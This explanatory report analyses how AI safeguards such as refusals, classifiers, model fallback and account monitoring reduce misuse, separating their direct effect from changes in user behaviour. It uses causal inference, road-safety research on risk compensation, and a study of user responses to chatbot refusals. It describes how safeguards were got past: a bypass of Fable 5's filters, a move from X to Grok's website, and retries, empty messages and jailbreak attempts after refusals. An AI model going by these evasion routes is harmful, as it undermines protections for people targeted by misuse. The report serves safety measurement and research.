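# Separating an AI safeguard's direct effect on misuse from its effect on how users behave

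## What does it mean to say that a safeguard reduces misuse?

Safeguards are measures meant to keep people from using an AI chatbot to do harm, such as breaking into computers or making sexual images of real people. A safeguard can reduce misuse by stopping a harmful request. It can also change what people request, because those who run into it may rephrase, try again, give up or go to another system. Saying that a safeguard "reduces misuse" leaves open which of these happened and what counts as misuse.

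In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic had just released, and got it to point out vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what goes into and comes out of the main one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is a block rate, the share of a chosen set of attacks that the classifier stops. Two other measures of reduced misuse can't be inferred from it. Anthropic could report the fall in harmful outputs after launch, meaning answers that give real users what the classifier should withhold. It could also try to report the fall in harm in the world, which here would mean fewer successful break-ins.

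These figures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people a week each try the technique once, and before the new filter all of them get what they want. The filter stops 990. Of those, 400 reword the request and 100 of the 400 succeed, so the chatbot now produces 110 harmful outputs instead of 1,000, a fall of 89%. Another 300 get an answer to the same request from a different model. If that answer is just as useful, 410 people still get what they wanted, and harm falls by only 59%, assuming it is proportional to their number.

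The 300 are plausible. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon exercise on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had written. One of the weaker models was Claude Opus 4.8, which receives the requests that Fable 5's filter blocks. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. If so, blocking it may barely reduce harm in the world.

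Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs. According to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), about half the images in a sample of 20,000 from late December 2025 showed people in minimal attire, and by 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%. But Grok's total output also rose, from 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December to more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, according to The New York Times (2026). A tenth of the later total is about 440,000 images, nearly three times the 156,000 or so that make up half of the earlier one. So if the volume stayed that high, the number of these images could have risen even though their share fell fivefold.

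The users had changed as well. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that on 9 January Grok began telling people on X that they needed a paid subscription to make images. X did not announce its technical measures against editing pictures of real people until 14 January, and Euronews (2026) reported that people could get around them by using Grok's own website. AI Forensics found that Grok produced far more explicit pictures there than on X. The drop on X therefore combines the effects of at least a new filter, a smaller and different group of users, and misuse that moved to Grok's website.

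Harm in the world is the hardest of these to count. Systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for most risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Companies mostly publish data on their own actions. For example, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. A higher number of bans next year could mean better detection or more abuse.

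### Kinds of safeguard, and what the user sees

People can react only to what they notice or guess about a safeguard, so some kinds of safeguard can change how people behave more than others.

In trained refusal, the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. The user sees an ordinary reply that says no or, sometimes, gives a partial answer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse help with planning violence but to discuss violence for educational or historical reasons, leaving out operational detail. Someone who gets a partial answer may not realise that anything is missing.

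Input and output filters are classifiers separate from the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which one classifier rejects harmful requests before the model sees them, and another reads the request and answer together and blocks the answer if necessary. The user sees a notice. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, users first see a notice about additional safety checks and then, if the answer fails them, the message "This content can't be shown", according to OpenAI's explanation to customers.

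With fallback, a filter passes the request to a weaker model instead of ending the exchange. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes how this works for two of its models. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The checks also cover files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. Anthropic says that editing the message before retrying often helps. This advice is for people with legitimate work, but someone with bad intentions would also try rewording and retrying.

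Monitoring with account action works across many requests. Automated systems flag an account, trained staff may review it, and the company may suspend or ban the user. Until then, the user may see no sign of this. For business customers who reach the models through their own software, the first sign may be an error code and a temporary loss of access, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. A run of risky requests can also trigger extra checks on everything the account sends for a while, including unrelated requests. The safeguard and the user's behaviour can therefore affect each other.

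Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes warnings that tell people their prompts appear to break the rules. Such a warning doesn't block anything on its own, so it can affect misuse only by changing what people do next.

At the other extreme, a hidden safeguard gives people no announcement to respond to, though someone who gets a poor answer may still ask again. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that would make its help less effective on requests about building leading language models, without a notice or a switch. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible.

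### Two pathways from safeguard to misuse

In causal inference, let A be 1 when the safeguard is active and 0 when it is not. Let Y be the misuse outcome, such as the number of harmful outputs a user obtains in a month. Each user then has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the safeguard active and Y(0) without it. Nobody can observe both for the same user in the same month, so researchers compare averages over groups. The exact comparison a study sets out to measure is its estimand, and Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, urges researchers to state it before they fit any model. The next step, identification, is to show that the available data, under stated assumptions, are enough to compute the estimand.

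User behaviour, B, covers what people ask, how they phrase it, how often they try and whether they leave. It belongs between the other two:

```
          B (user behaviour)
         ↗                  ↘
A (safeguard) ───────────→ Y (misuse outcome)
```

Each arrow means "has an effect on". Because part of the safeguard's effect passes through B, B is a mediator. Write B(1) for a user's behaviour with the safeguard and B(0) for the same user's behaviour without it. With E[ ] for the average over users, the total effect is

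E[Y(1, B(1))] − E[Y(0, B(0))],

the change in misuse when people are free to adapt. It takes in both routes from A to Y.

Gonçalves, Olliaro and colleagues (2026), in *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour*, draw the same diagram for vaccination, where B might be the number of people someone meets and Y is disease. They do not discuss AI, so applying their reasoning to a safeguard extends it. The analogy is imperfect because a filter acts on the words the user chooses.

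The same total effect can come from very different mixtures of direct effects and changes in user behavior. Without a filter, the group of users in each invented case below would send 100 harmful requests and get 100 harmful outputs.

| What users do | Requests sent | Share blocked | Harmful outputs | Total effect | Effect if they still sent the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 100 | 60% | 40 | −60 | −60 |
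| Try again when blocked | 200 | 80% | 40 | −60 | −80 |
| Take fright at the notice | 50 | 20% | 40 | −60 | −20 |

The last column is a simple example of what the vaccine researchers call the natural direct effect, the change in misuse if people behaved as they would have without the safeguard. If the notice scares users off, most of the benefit comes from the notice, and a company that hid the filter to annoy fewer customers would lose that benefit. If users instead keep trying, the filter's direct effect in reducing misuse is larger than its total effect.

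### What a randomised trial settles

Suppose a company switches a safeguard on only for accounts that look suspicious. Those users will probably misuse the system more than the rest, so comparing the two groups would make the safeguard look harmful. Bad intent is a confounder because it makes users more likely both to get the safeguard and to misuse the system. Assigning the safeguard at random solves this, because intent then differs between the groups only by chance. As Gonçalves and colleagues note, a randomised trial in which people know what they received gives the total effect by design.

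Comparing behaviour between the groups in such a trial also shows whether the safeguard changes average behaviour. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two such trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, with 100,000 users each. One filter cut views of offensive comments by 12%, and a later, faster one cut views of offensive posts by 95%. They found no significant change in either trial in how often people visited, what they read or what they posted, including offensive posts. If a safeguard changes nobody's behaviour, the arrow from A to B disappears and the total effect is the direct effect. However, Nextdoor's filter hid posts from readers without stopping anyone from posting, so people whose posts were hidden had less to react to than someone whose request a chatbot refuses.

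When the safeguard changes behaviour, randomising it is not enough to separate its direct effect from its effect through behaviour, because users still choose how they behave. Suppose that, within the safeguarded group, people who reword their requests obtain more harmful outputs than people who do not. Some of that gap comes from the rewording, and some comes from differences between the people, since those who reword may be more determined and skilled and would have obtained more anyway. Skill and determination therefore confound the effect of B on Y, and randomising A does not balance them between users who reword and users who do not.

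Medical researchers know this difficulty well. *Applying causal mediation methods to clinical trial data* explains that randomisation in clinical trials prevents confounding of the treatment's total effect and its effect on the mediator, but the mediator's effect on the outcome may still be confounded. *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* describes this confounding as a major difficulty in trials of surgery. Enrolling more people makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. The table above avoids the problem only because it treats all requests as equally easy to block.

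### Compared with what?

A safeguard's measured effect depends on what it is compared with. Clymer and colleagues consider three scenarios: no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and the same assistant with safeguards. Suppose, again with invented figures, that these lead to 10, 30 and 14 successful attacks a year. The safeguards then prevent 16 attacks, but the safeguarded assistant still leads to 4 more than there would be with no assistant. A company could truthfully report either number. Clymer and colleagues base their risk estimate on the comparison with no assistant. They assume that novices send the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant, but spend longer trying to evade the safeguards. Their estimate therefore accounts for the extra time spent on evasion but for no other change in behaviour.

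The choice of comparison can even reverse the sign of the effect, as it does here. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the same is true of chatbots' effects in general. In one experiment Tappin discusses, fifteen minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness and fifteen minutes of YouTube did not, but the chatbot did no better than a conversation with an anonymous stranger.

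The realistic alternative to a new safeguard is often an older one. Fable 5 already had a filter when Anthropic trained the new one, so the launch could change misuse only by the difference between the two. Users had also had time to adapt to the older filter. People who learn to reword their requests under one filter keep doing so under the next, so even without the new safeguard they would behave differently from people who had never encountered a filter.

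Even if the comparison is with the same system without the safeguard, and everyone agrees on which outcome to count, neither a block rate nor a randomised launch is enough to determine how much the safeguard would reduce misuse if people behaved as they would have without it. Another open question is whether anyone can work that out from data that a provider has or could collect.

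## Do people take more risks when they are better protected?

Road-safety researchers have long doubted that drivers behave the same way once they are better protected. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes a 1938 paper in which Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn the shorter stopping distance and leave the same relative margin as before. Hedlund said in a lecture on injury prevention that people "use up" the added safety. This is usually called risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels better protected.

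The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim of this kind in 1975. In the mid to late 1960s the US government had required new cars to have several safety features, including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without such devices. But when Peltzman examined US accident data from 1947 to 1972, he found that total deaths were no lower than he would have expected without the rules. Deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and property-damage accidents had increased. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reports that he was most confident in his finding that the rules had not affected the highway death rate.

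### Why protection might invite risk

Driving faster gets people where they are going sooner, but it makes a crash more likely. Let s be a driver's speed, v(s) the value of driving at that speed, p(s) the chance of a crash, d the chance that a crash kills the driver, and L the cost the driver puts on dying. A rational driver picks the speed that makes

v(s) − p(s) × d × L

as large as possible. At that speed, the benefit of going slightly faster just equals the extra expected cost. A seat belt lowers d, so the extra cost of going faster falls while the benefit stays the same. The driver therefore speeds up until the two are equal again. Crashes become more frequent, and a pedestrian who gets hit has no belt.

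This argument gives the direction of the response but not its size. Suppose a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in any given crash. If drivers respond by taking more risks and crash 20% more often, their risk of death still falls by 40%, so they have offset only part of the benefit. If they crash twice as often, they have offset all of it, and if they crash more often than that, the belt has made them less safe. Vrolix points out that Peltzman's theory does not predict which of these will happen. Peltzman estimated from the data that the offset was complete.

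Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, puts all these cases into one formula:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change in safety.

The expected change is what would happen if road users behaved exactly as before, and f measures their response. In the example above, 20% more crashes gives f = −0.2, and twice as many gives f = −1.

| Value of f | What happens to the expected benefit | An example from Evans |
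|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | It grows | The 1974 US speed limit of 55 mph, which may also have slowed drivers on other roads |
| About 0 | It arrives in full | Protective beams inside car doors |
| Between −1 and 0 | Part of it is lost | Studded tyres, which Swedish drivers used partly to take curves faster |
| −1 | All of it is lost | Traffic signals, which changed the types of crash but not the total |
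| Below −1 | Safety gets worse | Painted pedestrian crossings |

Evans does not discuss AI or use the vocabulary of causal inference, but his expected change matches the idea of a natural direct effect, and his actual change matches the total effect. We can therefore calculate f for the invented chatbot users in the previous section. For those who try again when blocked, the expected change is 80 fewer harmful outputs and the actual change is 60 fewer, so f = −0.25. For those frightened by the notice, the expected change is 20 fewer and the actual change is 60 fewer, so f = 2. The term "risk compensation" covers only the first group. Evans prefers "human behavior feedback" because people respond in both directions, and because the older term implies a particular reason for their response.

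Painted crossings are Evans's clearest case of a measure that backfired. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. The painted crossings were busier, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. Another possible explanation is that different sorts of people used the two kinds of crossing, which the pedestrian counts would not show.

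### The risk thermostat

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people accept a target level of risk in return for what they want, and they adjust their behaviour whenever the risk they perceive differs from that target. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this to a thermostat. Opening a window cools a house for a while, but then the heating brings the temperature back to the setting. Similarly, under Wilde's theory, safer cars should reduce accidents only until drivers notice that the roads have become safer, and only a change in the target has a lasting effect.

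In Evans's terms, Peltzman estimated that f was about −1 for one set of rules. Wilde predicts that f will be −1 in the long run for every measure that doesn't change people's target level of risk.

Supporters of risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behavior to keep risk at a target level, often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first because drivers found the change frightening and took more care, but accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year. This is good evidence that drivers respond to perceived danger, but weak evidence that they have a target level of risk. Driving on the right is no more dangerous than driving on the left once people are used to it, so almost any theory would predict that accident rates would return to normal.

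Vrolix raises the deeper problem that Wilde does not explain in detail how people set their target level of risk or how to measure it. If deaths fall permanently after a new safety rule, a defender of Wilde's theory can always reply that the target must have fallen too.

### Seat belts

Seat-belt laws offer a good test because US states adopted them at different times, and because some people at risk on the roads, such as pedestrians, don't wear belts. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997, and separated deaths inside cars from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A belt can directly protect people inside the car, but it can affect the other groups only by changing how people drive. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists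 should die.

People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so simply comparing belt use with deaths would be misleading. Cohen and Einav therefore looked at the changes in belt use that seat belt laws produced. A law raised use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and by about 11 points if they could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else. Greater use reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. Some earlier studies had found that belts endangered people outside cars. Cohen and Einav reproduced some of those results, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for people's reasons for buckling up.

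Belts still saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official estimate was 5,536. This gap could exist even if belts don't make people drive more carelessly. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, and they probably crash less, so belting them saves fewer lives than belting average drivers would.

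*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers for not wearing a seatbelt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths inside cars, and most models again showed no change in deaths outside them. The benefit also did not fade over time, whereas it should if drivers take more risks until they are back at their usual level of danger. In one model, the reduction was about 4% in the first year, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and about 8% after four or more years.

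Drivers may still change their behaviour somewhat. Only about 5,000 people a year died outside cars in Cohen and Einav's data, against 35,000 inside, so a small effect would be hard to detect. When Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to populous states, stricter enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four models. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites an experiment in which people who did not usually wear belts drove faster and closer to the car in front when made to wear one. But Evans describes a test-track study in which putting on or taking off a belt made no systematic difference to speed. He puts f for belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2.

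Peltzman's original result has not held up well. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset but a much larger engineering benefit. In an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but still defends the theory. He thinks the remaining dispute is about how large the response is in each case.

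### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer and usually stops sooner. One analysis of past crashes in Germany predicted that fitting antilock brakes to every car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes.

Researchers in Munich tested this by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Evans reports that drivers with antilock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no change in the total. The additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm, though by less than engineers had predicted. The Munich researchers identified six ways drivers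 compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

American insurance data look similar. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a Highway Loss Data Institute comparison of 1991 car models without antilock brakes and 1992 models with them. Owners made about 8 claims per 100 vehicles in both groups, and the average claim was $2,215 without the brakes and $2,293 with them. Neither the rate of claims nor their average size differed significantly, even in northern states in winter, when the brakes should have helped most.

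A missing benefit does not prove that drivers compensated, since the engineers' prediction could have been too high. Drivers can also misuse a new device. In one early accident, a police officer in a chase felt the unfamiliar vibration of the antilock brakes and took his foot off the pedal. More direct evidence of compensation comes from a test track, where drivers who had practised with antilock brakes on wet surfaces went slightly faster, and their emergency stopping distance was no shorter than with ordinary brakes. Among 213 taxi drivers on their way to an airport, those with antilock brakes also followed the car in front more closely. But the taxis were not randomly assigned, so the two groups of drivers may have differed in other ways.

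One experiment measured the offset unusually clearly by varying how fast a car could accelerate. Evans and a colleague had people in a stationary car choose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an approaching car. The more powerful setting gave drivers an extra half-second of safety, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting smaller gaps. That is 74% of the extra margin, or f = −0.74.

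Sometimes riskier behaviour seems to cancel out the whole benefit of a protection. In Finland, researchers put reflector posts along randomly selected road sections totalling 548 km and compared them with 586 km of road without posts. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and the accident rate did not fall and if anything rose, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia.

### Vaccines, masks and HIV prevention

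COVID-19 vaccination is closer to the case for which vaccine researchers use the term "natural direct effect", but the evidence on behaviour is weaker. Gonçalves and colleagues cite online surveys in France in which vaccinated people were less likely than unvaccinated people to avoid social gatherings and to wear masks in some of the months studied. Among people in Canada with other illnesses, those who were vaccinated had more social contacts during the third wave than those who were not.

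These studies compare people who chose to get vaccinated with people who did not. Someone may get vaccinated because they expect to meet a lot of people, which would look like risk compensation even if vaccination did not change their behavior. The bias can also hide risk compensation. In some countries unvaccinated people were the least likely to follow public-health measures, and if vaccinated people are more careful to begin with, they could relax considerably and still look careful by comparison. Gonçalves and colleagues say only that risk compensation "might not be pervasive" and that studies should allow for it.

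Face masks allow a simpler test, because researchers can measure how far apart people stand. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people did come closer, but that this compensation was at best partial. The study also distinguishes compensation, which is a behavior, from homeostasis, a proposed mental mechanism for restoring a preferred level of risk. People moving closer to someone in a mask is evidence of compensation, but it is not enough to show homeostasis.

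The same caution applies to pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, medicine that people without HIV take to avoid infection. The worry is that people who take it will have riskier sex. *Give PrEP a chance* argues for dropping the idea of risk compensation here, partly because Peltzman's founding result was wrong, and partly because researchers confuse compensation with disinhibition. A drunk person who takes sexual risks may have stopped caring about the danger, whereas someone who compensates still cares but believes the danger has fallen. The distinction is useful, but we need data on people taking PrEP to know how they behave, and Peltzman's mistakes about cars don't provide it.

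### When people adapt most

Drivers seem to offset much of the safety benefit of antilock brakes by driving less carefully, but little of the benefit of seat belts. This may be because better brakes let drivers go faster or follow more closely on every trip with the same chance of crashing as before, while a belt helps only in a crash, which most drivers don't expect.

People usually also have to notice the protection before they take more risks. Better brakes invite people to drive faster but shatterproof windscreens do not, according to *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence*. Evans makes the same point about the beams inside car doors, which few drivers know are there. Lack of awareness may also explain why the Nextdoor filters described earlier had no measurable effect on what people posted.

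In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) gave adults an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and told them the headgear was only there for eye tracking. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in laboratory tasks, even though it could not protect them from anything in those tasks. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind. If so, protective equipment can affect people even when they don't think of it as protection, though these participants did know they were wearing it.

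Bjoernskau argues in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that drivers take more risk only if they have both a motive and a way to act on it. A driver stuck in heavy traffic, for example, can't use better brakes to drive faster.

### People whom a safeguard blocks

Drivers want their seat belts to work, and people who get vaccinated want the vaccine to work, but someone trying to get attack code out of a chatbot wants its filter to fail. The incentives also differ, because a seat belt makes fast driving less dangerous for the driver, while a filter makes misuse harder for the misuser. The argument for risk compensation therefore gives no reason to expect a filter to lead to more attempts at misuse, and the same economic reasoning implies that some people would give up.

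Some people who are blocked by a safeguard will look for another way to get what they want. Peltzman says in the interview with Strong that regulation "doesn't take the basic incentive away", and this is truer of people whom a rule blocks than of people whom it protects. Similarly, the ILO Encyclopaedia notes that workplace safety rules can never cover every undesirable thing that people might do.

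In 2010, for example, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin introduced a version that was harder to crush and therefore harder to snort or inject. Some people who had misused the old pills moved to heroin. Counting only OxyContin misuse would leave out the harm from heroin and make the new pill look better than it was.

How much a substitute matters depends on how many people switch to it and how harmful it is. Suppose a barrier stops a group of people, and a share k of them switch to a substitute that does r times as much harm per person. The barrier then prevents only a fraction 1 − k × r of the harm it seemed to stop, so f = −k × r. If 40% switch to something equally harmful, f is −0.4. If the substitute is three times as harmful, f is −1.2, and the barrier does more harm than good even though most people did not switch.

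For a chatbot, k is likely to be high among people who can see that a filter has blocked them, badly want the answer, and can get it from another system in a minute. It is likely to be low among people who were just curious. We therefore can't assume that an estimate of f from seat belts or vaccines applies to misuse.

Risk compensation in the original sense is more likely among people who rely on the safeguard. A company that installs a filter might feel safe enough to review fewer conversations by hand, or to give the model access to more sensitive tools. That would be the closest parallel to the driver with better brakes, but it is an inference from the driving research, which did not test it.

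## How do people respond when an AI system refuses, filters or monitors them?

When a chatbot's safeguard stops people, they may give up, try again or switch to another system. People may also change what they do without ever being stopped. They may avoid legitimate topics for fear of being flagged, or do less checking of their own because they trust the system to catch problems. The table shows whether each response increases or reduces misuse, compared with a safeguard that left everyone's behaviour unchanged.

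| Response | Harmful outputs from this system | Harm in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up | Fewer | Less |
| Retrying or rewording | More, if any attempt succeeds | More |
| Leaving for another system | Fewer | More, unless the other system also refuses or is less useful |
| Avoiding legitimate topics | No change | Little change, but legitimate users lose help |
| Relaxing one's own care | More, if people had been catching what the safeguard misses | More |

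### Giving up or trying again

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what people do straight after a chatbot refuses them. Chatbots refuse mostly risky requests, and people who make risky requests often leave after one message whatever the reply, so comparing all refused conversations with all answered ones would overstate the effect of refusal. With the model Koala-13b, for example, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to about 3 points when Kireyev compared similar requests.

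The method relies on randomness in how chatbots choose their words, which can lead the same model to refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. One request for a synopsis of an invented *Encanto* episode appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused in nine of them and answered in one, and which one got the answer was largely luck.

The conversations come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from a research site where people tried out different models in 2023, and WildChat contains conversations from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Kireyev kept only English opening messages that OpenAI's moderation tool had given at least a slight risk score, because refusals are concentrated among those messages. Another AI model then labelled each first reply as a refusal or not.

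Let R be 1 if the chatbot refused the opening request and 0 if it answered, and let C be 1 if the user then sent another message. The estimand is

E[C(1) − C(0) | R = 1],

where C(1) is what the user does after a refusal and C(0) is what the same user would do after an answer. This is the change that refusals caused in the conversations where they happened. C(0) is missing for those conversations, so Kireyev estimated it from answered conversations with similar requests. One model predicted m(X), the chance that a user continues after an answer, and another predicted e(X), the chance of a refusal, where X is the content and risk score of the opening message. With n refused conversations, the estimate is

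(1/n) × [ Σ over refused (C − m(X)) − Σ over answered (e(X) / (1 − e(X))) × (C − m(X)) ].

The sum over refused conversations compares what people did with what they would probably have done after an answer. In one refused *Encanto* conversation, m(X) was 0.293 and the user left, so that conversation adds −0.293. The sum over answered conversations corrects for errors in the predictions, giving most weight to requests that the chatbot would usually refuse.

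This approach works only if, among requests with the same X, nothing else influences both the refusal and the user's next move. The wording of a request could influence both in ways that X doesn't capture. Kireyev calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result. In six of the 13 most precise cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal.

Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 combinations of model and dataset. Thirteen of those combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. There was no clear effect in the other six.

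| Model | Conversations | Change in share who continued (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
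| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

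Some of the small estimates are weak evidence of how people react to refusals. Kireyev's figures imply that only about 2% of the people GPT-4.1-mini refused would have continued if it had answered, so the refusals could have deterred very few of them. Llama-13b is the only model in the table without chat or safety training, and Kireyev suggests that its users may not mind refusals for that reason. But when a different AI model labelled the refusals, the Llama estimate became −2.4 points and statistically significant.

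Leaving a conversation also doesn't always mean giving up, since someone who opens a new chat and pastes in the same request counts as having left. This may be common, because in the three largest WildChat samples, 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs of conversations came from the same internet address. In one of these pairs, a user sent GPT-4 Turbo practically the same request twice in a month, left when it refused and carried on when it answered. If the refusal came first, the user tried again but was still counted as having left.

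Most people who continued after a refusal kept trying to get an answer. Kireyev had an AI model classify 3,046 messages that followed refusals. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% used jailbreak tactics (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), compared with 6.5% after an answer. Only 10% moved to a new topic. Refusals probably provoke some of these jailbreak attempts, but they also drive away people who were only mildly interested, leaving a more determined group.

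### The users who kept trying

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model for which refusals seemed to make people noticeably more likely to continue. The estimated increase was 8.2 points, but the true effect could be a decrease. Many of the nearly 30,000 conversations came from the same people, and once Kireyev allowed for that, the interval ran from −5.9 to +22.2. Treating every conversation as independent would have given a much narrower interval, from 6.0 to 10.3.

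The apparent increase seems to come largely from persistent users who treated a refusal as a small obstacle. For them, the first refusal stopped one output but may not have stopped the misuse. After the chatbot refused, 41% of users' next messages were empty, compared with at most 5.5% for any other model. An empty message made the chatbot respond again, and in a spot check it often produced what it had just refused. In 78% of the messages with any text, users retried the request or escalated. When Kireyev matched refused conversations only with answered ones from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3.

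The two estimates for GPT-4o come from the same version of the model on the same platform. Refusals reduced continued use by 7.6 percentage points in the general sample and 2.9 in the risky one. Both estimates use only requests with some risk score, and the median score was higher in the general sample (0.18 against 0.14), so the difference doesn't show that people with worse intentions are harder to put off. Kireyev's figures imply that about 18% of refused users in the general sample would have continued if they had received an answer, against about 10% in the risky sample. Relative to those levels, refusals cut continued use by 42% and 29%, so the two effects are much closer than 7.6 and 2.9 suggest. An estimate from one group of users may therefore not hold for another, even with an identical model.

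These numbers may not apply to today's chatbots. The newest model in the study dates from April 2025, and most are from 2023 or 2024. Kireyev notes that the users of both sites were mostly enthusiasts and testers. The study follows each person for just one more message, so it doesn't show whether anyone came back the next day. The method also works only if the chatbot sometimes answers requests it usually refuses. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky requests, many of them so predictably that Kireyev could not get a precise estimate. A classifier that blocks a technique over 99% of the time, as Anthropic reports for Fable 5, would leave even fewer answered requests to compare with the refused ones.

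The study's biggest limit for separating the two pathways is that everyone in it was using a chatbot that already refused some requests. Some people opened with a ready-made jailbreak prompt, so they had adapted before the conversation began. Kireyev estimates how people respond to one refusal, given what they had already decided to ask. To find the natural direct effect, we would need to know what they would have asked a chatbot with no safeguard, and neither dataset contains that.

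The wording of a refusal may also affect what people do next. On GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, short refusals cut continued use by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, though the intervals overlap. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found that most models usually justified a refusal by saying the request was wrong, which puts the blame on the user. They suggest that the stated reason may influence whether people change their behaviour, lose trust or rephrase the request, but this is still a hypothesis because their experiment had no users. Users in earlier studies that they cite found brief denials more frustrating than informative ones, but a frustrated person might either leave or try again.

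### Going elsewhere and coming back

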